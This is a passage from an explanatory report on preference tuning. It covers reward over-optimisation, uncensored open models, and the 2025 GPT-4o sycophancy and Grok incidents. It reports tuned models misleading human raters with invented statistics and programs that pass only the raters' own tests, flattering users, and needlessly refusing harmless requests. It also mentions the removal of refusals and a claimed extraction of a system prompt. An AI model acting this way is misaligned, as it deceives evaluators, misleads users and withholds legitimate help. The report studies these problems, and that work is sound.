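The team started with instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them further with PPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of this last stage. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on choices from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

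| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance after RLHF. They kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

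The tuned models' wrong answers were harder to catch. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The tuned models' arguments were also self-contradictory less often. Their programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the rater's first test.

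Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning. In programming, a developer could avoid much of the problem by running more tests, but it is harder to avoid in long documents and other work that nobody can check quickly. The study used small models, strict time limits and yes-or-no verdicts, and its results might differ for experts who had a whole day. But many real raters spend even less time on an answer than the raters in this study did.

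### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

Tuning steers a language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of these answers are good, but others score highly because the reward model is wrong. Stronger tuning produces more of these wrongly scored answers, a problem called over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect of optimising a language model too far against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models by reinforcement learning or best-of-n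 sampling. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point. The true score's gain closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast the true score improves at first, and b measures how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). At half that distance, the model already has three quarters of that gain.

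Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the true score peaks when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Picking from only 16 answers gives a gain of 0.99, or 79 per cent of the maximum. Picking from far more than 1,400 would lower the true score, though the measured score would keep rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. True scores peaked higher with larger reward models and more comparisons, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In their experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point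 acted like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that point, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's choices standing in for the true score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

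Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely tune with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent. Experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, fitted the predicted curve well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

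The true score improved before it declined, so these results don't show that moderate preference tuning makes a model worse. But a developer can't tell when to stop by watching the reward model's score. Fresh comparisons collected during training help, because they cover the new kinds of answer the model has begun to write. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gain.

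But the "true" score in these experiments represents the raters' preferences. If raters are mistaken, as they often were in Wen and colleagues' study, new judgements will contain the same mistakes. Developers then need evidence that doesn't depend on a quick opinion, such as program tests, reference answers or judgements from experts who have more time.

### Whose preferences count

Even careful raters may disagree, and their views may differ from those of the people who use the model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on questions from American opinion polls. It compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The base models came closest to the views of people with lower incomes, moderate politics, and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. OpenAI's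 models tuned with human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, wealthy, well-educated and less religious people. The models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

Tuning therefore changed whose opinions the models reflected, which supports part of Hartford's complaint about political bias. The base models also matched some groups better than others, so they weren't neutral either. The study can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning, and a model's answers to a multiple-choice poll may not predict what it writes for a user. The models tested are also several generations old.

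One response is to ask a wider range of people than InstructGPT's small group of contractors. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers. The dataset links each rating to a survey the rater filled out. People from different backgrounds raised different subjects and ranked the models differently, so the choice of raters can affect which model appears best.

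Recruiting a broader group of raters still leaves open how to combine their views. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A on a question about values and 40 per cent prefer answer B, while the base model gives each answer half the time. A standard reward model learns a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the formula for ideal preference tuning, the tuned model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time if the penalty coefficient β is 1, 69 per cent if β is 0.5, and 98 per cent if β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers, even when the sample of raters is representative.

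Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer moral and political questions with statements that people with different opinions would endorse. They used a reward model to predict each person's approval separately, then combined the predictions. Researchers must still choose a rule for combining them, such as maximising average approval or protecting the least satisfied person, and they cannot derive that rule from preference data, however much they collect.

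Another approach, adapting answers to each user, avoids forcing one set of values on everyone, but it can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a description of the user placed just before the question. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised the rate, even when that person wasn't the current user. A long piece of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. A personalised model may therefore fit its user's tastes better but correct the user's mistakes less often.

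### Cleaning the preference data

Developers can clean preference data much as they clean pretraining text. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, some labeled by people and some by language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on each cleaned dataset, first by having it imitate the preferred answers and then by using DPO.

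The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models. If more than half of them scored the rejected answer above the preferred one, the method flagged the pair as unreliable. The researchers then either removed the flagged pairs or reversed their labels. The table gives the average score that a reward model outside the committee assigned to the finished models' answers.

| Preference dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
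|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs worked better than reversing them on every dataset. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. Reversing labels makes more sense in F-DPO, described earlier, which handles the narrower case where raters chose a false answer over a true one.

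Two other methods let the researchers choose how much data to remove. Yeh and Li report that removing 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs worked best, in line with earlier estimates of the share of unreliable labels in Anthropic's data. But the best amount ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the dataset and method, when GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with those of models trained on all the data.

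Removing the pairs the committee flagged also helped with most other base models and tuning methods, but with one alternative to DPO it lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. A more basic weakness of the evaluation is that reward models cleaned the data and another reward model graded most of the results. If all of these models score long or agreeable answers too highly, cleaning won't remove that bias and it won't show up in the grades.

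Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, looked for conflicts within the judgements. The UltraFeedback dataset scores answers separately on several qualities, and in nearly 30 per cent of its examples these scores conflict, for instance when one answer is more helpful but less truthful than the other. The team trained a small reward model for each quality, kept the pairs on which the scores agreed most, and used only those for DPO. They report that training on the selected 30 per cent of the data gave better results than training on all of it.

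However, discarding conflicts removes the pairs in which one answer is more pleasing and the other more accurate, and a model needs to learn from such pairs to put accuracy first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a more targeted kind of cleaning, in which developers check how often the data reward agreement with valid and invalid claims, then give more weight to examples where the user needed correcting.

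Disagreement between judges can also reflect a difference in values. If a committee removes every pair on which most of its members reject the rater's choice, it will remove careless ratings, but it may also remove careful choices by people whose views the members don't share. Datasets such as PRISM record who made each choice, so developers can check whether their cleaning removes one group's judgements more often than another's.

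## What released models have shown

A new version of a released model may combine changes to its training text, tuning, instructions and surrounding software, whereas researchers running an experiment try to change one thing at a time. If the new version behaves badly, outsiders usually can't tell which change was responsible, and sometimes the company can't either. Releases are still useful evidence because they involve real users and often much larger models than researchers can afford to train. The cases below concern uncensored models and tuned assistants, and none involves a model that relies on cleaned text alone.

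### Who makes and uses uncensored models

Many people remove the safeguards from openly released models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Makers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after a new tool automated much of the work.

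At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model, 61 per cent of them only one. Copying is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 per cent of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that further copies are still circulating. Taking down an uncensored model at its source therefore does little to limit its spread.

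Other counts differ because they cover different things. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published in May 2026, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 entries, including copies, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. His search terms included "roleplay", so he may have counted some models that had not been altered to stop refusals. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. Downloads may also exceed users, because one person or company can download the same model many times.

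10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16 per cent each, and about 6 per cent were for sexual role-play or stories. The Dolphin series, which Hartford started, powered 30 per cent of the projects, largely because a popular catalogue of models makes it easy to install.

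10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the projects, and it labelled 25 per cent explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. The malicious group includes tools for fraud and malware, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". That criterion is open to interpretation, and nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human ones. Public projects are also a poor guide to private use, because criminals have good reasons not to publish code and novelists who use uncensored models rarely write software for them. The 25 per cent therefore doesn't measure the share of users who mean harm.

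Reporters have found examples of both harmful and beneficial uses. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. It also quotes specialists who say that such models can help with cybersecurity research and let police simulate possible attacks. These are anecdotes, and NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

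Uncensored models are also sold commercially. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to mainstream models, paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored one and reports that it refuses only 2.2 per cent of the time. Such services were still unusual in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that offers models from many companies.

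### How they compare with the originals

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. 10a Labs gives 74.1 per cent for the altered models, a figure from an earlier draft of the study. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

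The comparison is imperfect because not all 20 altered models were derived from the five unaltered ones, and one of those five, a small DeepSeek model, already complied with 39 per cent of the requests. Sokhansanj also counted several kinds of request as "unsafe", basing some on Chinese rules about social stability and others on European Union law. A model could therefore raise its score by answering a political question that many people outside China would consider harmless. Higher compliance with such questions supports Hartford's complaint that one alignment can't suit every culture, but higher compliance with requests about fraud supports his critics.

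Compliance rose least on requests for biased content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who alter models may not be trying to make them more prejudiced. A model that has lost most of its refusals can still keep some of the other habits it learned in training.

404 Media found something similar when a reporter tried two of Hartford's early models. When the reporter asked about suicide, Dolphin first gave a warning and a helpline number but provided harmful information when the reporter insisted, while ChatGPT declined. On a question about race and intelligence, Dolphin replied that no scientific evidence supported the claim, while Hartford's uncensored version of WizardLM said there was some. A handful of questions can't measure how often either model behaves this way, but they show that two uncensored models from the same developer can give opposite answers.

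Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some models altered to remove refusals keep a "bubbly persona" and cheerfully encourage a user who proposes violence. If that is common, removing refusals can leave a model's sycophancy in place while taking away one of the few things that limited it.

The effect on ordinary abilities depends on the method used to alter the model. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, altered six small models in two ways. The first lowered average scores on ordinary tests by 2.2 per cent, with little change in hallucination. The second lowered them by 13.4 per cent and sharply increased hallucination.

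None of the altered models had a higher average score than its original. If training to refuse had suppressed general ability, removing the refusals might have restored some of it, so this result counts against one version of the alignment tax. It doesn't show whether alignment tuning as a whole reduces ability, because the altered models keep the rest of their tuning. Halloran made these models himself, and the altered models people download may be better or worse.

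*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), named after a common way of removing refusals, used identical prompts to compare official versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with uncensored versions by a single maker. The uncensored models made measurably different decisions from the originals. The uncensored Gemma expressed less confidence and the uncensored Qwen more, so the side effects depend on the model. The paper attributes the uncensored models' apparent edge in its economic task to market conditions, not skill.

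The study also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. A pilot compared two versions compressed with different software, and a cleaner test overturned the main finding. In another case, an outdated file that came with a shared model garbled the prompt without warning. Someone who finds an uncensored model cleverer or duller than the original may be noticing the effect of a similar problem.

### Two failures in 2025

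In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each had to undo a change to its popular assistant, and each published an explanation.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What users saw | Flattery, and encouragement of doubts, anger and impulsive acts | Antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler |
| What the company blamed | Several training changes in combination, including a new reward based on users' ratings | Three lines of obsolete instructions that a software update brought back |
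| How long it lasted | About five days | 16 hours |
| First remedy | New instructions, then a return to the previous version | Pausing Grok's replies, then removing the instructions |

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After instruction tuning, OpenAI trained the model using reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

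Changing how two rewards are weighted can reverse a model's behaviour even if neither reward changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a candid one on the main reward but 0.6 higher on users' ratings. The flattering answer is 0.2 behind overall if the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, and 0.1 ahead if they make up half. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would flatter 12 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, according to the formula for ideal preference tuning with β at 0.1.

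The bias in user approval that helped spoil the update's training also helped it pass OpenAI's testing. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and it did well on the company's standard tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

The behaviour contradicted OpenAI's written standard for its models, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). The standard has a section against sycophancy, so writing down the right preferences was not enough to make the model follow them.

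The case can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data. The system prompt, the instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation, may also have contributed. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted this prompt and found changes that could explain the flattery. But he compared the update's prompt with the one in use after the withdrawal, and OpenAI says it had rewritten the instructions that Sunday night as a quick fix, so some of the differences he found may have been part of that fix.

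The episode is good evidence against treating users' immediate approval as the measure of a good answer. It doesn't show that OpenAI should have done without preference tuning, because the version OpenAI restored was also preference-tuned, with a different balance of rewards.

Grok's failure began with its system prompt rather than its training. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI tested parts of the prompt separately and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo any hate speech already in the conversation and to set aside its core values to be engaging.

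Grok was a tuned model told to be less restrained, so it was neither a base model nor an uncensored one. InstructGPT also became more toxic when researchers told it to be biased. Tuning a model to be obedient gives a lot of power to whoever writes its instructions, including careless operators.

Other accounts put some of the blame elsewhere. In *PolitiFact*'s *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) noted that xAI had already told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, but she thought the material Grok draws on had probably contributed as well. Musk went further, writing in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the model beneath the instructions. He expected the next foundation model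 to be much better.

If Musk is right, the case supports cleaning the training data as well as writing better instructions. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may learn hateful text in pretraining and produce it only when something in the prompt triggers it. But xAI repaired Grok by changing its instructions, not its training text, so the case doesn't test what cleaner data would have done. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company also told users it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Those steps might have contributed to any later improvement.

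### How a recent open model combines filtering and tuning

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows in some detail how a developer now combines the methods that this debate treats as alternatives. Beam is an open model with 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection trained it for safety at four points:

1. **Filtering.** Before pretraining, automatic filters removed sexual content and removed or blanked out personal information. Reflection also removed duplicate passages, partly so that the model would be less likely to memorise them.
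2. **Instruction tuning.** Reflection made a separate safety version of the pretrained model and tuned it on examples that covered harmful requests, attempts to get round its safeguards, and harmless requests that look harmful. In each round, the team looked for prompts that made the model give dangerous help or refuse without reason, and added them to the data.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** A language model judged the safety version's answers. Refusing a harmful request or steering the conversation elsewhere earned a pass, and so did answering a harmless one.
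4. **Merging.** The final model learned from both the safety version and another version trained for skills such as coding.

To make the examples for the second stage, a language model read Reflection's written safety policy along with a request, then wrote several answers with its reasoning. A judge discarded any that helped with harm or refused a harmless request. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning to read as general thinking about safety rather than a recital of the policy. Beam's safety version then trained on these examples without seeing the policy, so that it would learn to reason about safety by itself. Anthropic also got better results from examples that included reasons.

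According to Reflection, Beam's safety training grades each answer as pass or fail and, like Olmo 3's preference tuning, does not rely on people to choose between two answers. Human judgement still shapes the training through the policy and the judge's instructions, and people hired by outside companies supplied some of the training tasks.

The filters were modest compared with those in the experiments on dangerous knowledge. Reflection says that future models will have filters for individual kinds of harm. Beam still has a lot of biological knowledge, scoring 48.5 per cent on a test of routine molecular biology, compared with a reference score of 33 per cent for human experts. Most of its protection against misuse therefore depends on its later training, which people who make uncensored models try to undo. Reflection argues that the release adds little risk because comparable open models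 already exist.

### Refusals of harmless requests

In Reflection's own test, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The test covers categories of harm, so its harmless requests probably concern sensitive subjects, and Beam would probably refuse everyday requests, such as for a recipe, far less often. Even so, its failure to answer nearly a fifth of the harmless requests supports the complaint that safety training interferes with legitimate work. Reflection reports that none of the open models it compared did better on both measures.

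Gains on one measure often came with losses on the other. During reinforcement learning, the safety version's success with harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent relative to the instruction-tuned version, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. Merging then lowered the first measure by 4.4 per cent and raised the second by 9.9 per cent. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the two stages together raised success with harmful requests by about 3.5 per cent and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by about 1.6 per cent.

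The mix of tasks may explain part of the swing towards refusal. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed 83 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for a model that answered everything. A developer who wanted fewer needless refusals could use more harmless tasks or give them more weight, without dropping the training. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4 when it rewarded the model for answering requests known to be safe.

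Size helped as well. In an early trial, Reflection increased the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and method the same. Needless refusals fell by 48.7 per cent, while the success rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1 per cent. This is closer to a controlled experiment than most evidence from released models. It suggests that some over-refusal occurs because small models can't distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous, and that this problem should shrink as models improve.

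Beam's final figures can't show what each stage contributed, because Reflection does not report results for a finished version without the filters or for one without the reinforcement learning. Reflection also designed the test, and the test's judge used much the same rules as the judge that supplied the training rewards. A model can learn to satisfy a particular judge, so results from outside testers would be stronger evidence.

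### What OpenAI promised to change

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, but it did not propose to tune its models less. It also said it would hold back a model over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even if users liked it in trials.

In its earlier account, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. In the later one, it added that it would give more weight to hands-on trials by its experts, let some users volunteer to try certain models before release, and publish the known limitations of its updates.

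A leading company with years of experience in tuning models can still produce a model that it doesn't trust to stay within set limits. Critics can fairly cite this against anyone who treats later training as a guarantee. But a failed test doesn't show which stage of training was at fault, or give any reason to think that the model would have stayed within its limits with less tuning. A base model has learned to continue text, so someone still has to teach it which actions a user has authorised.
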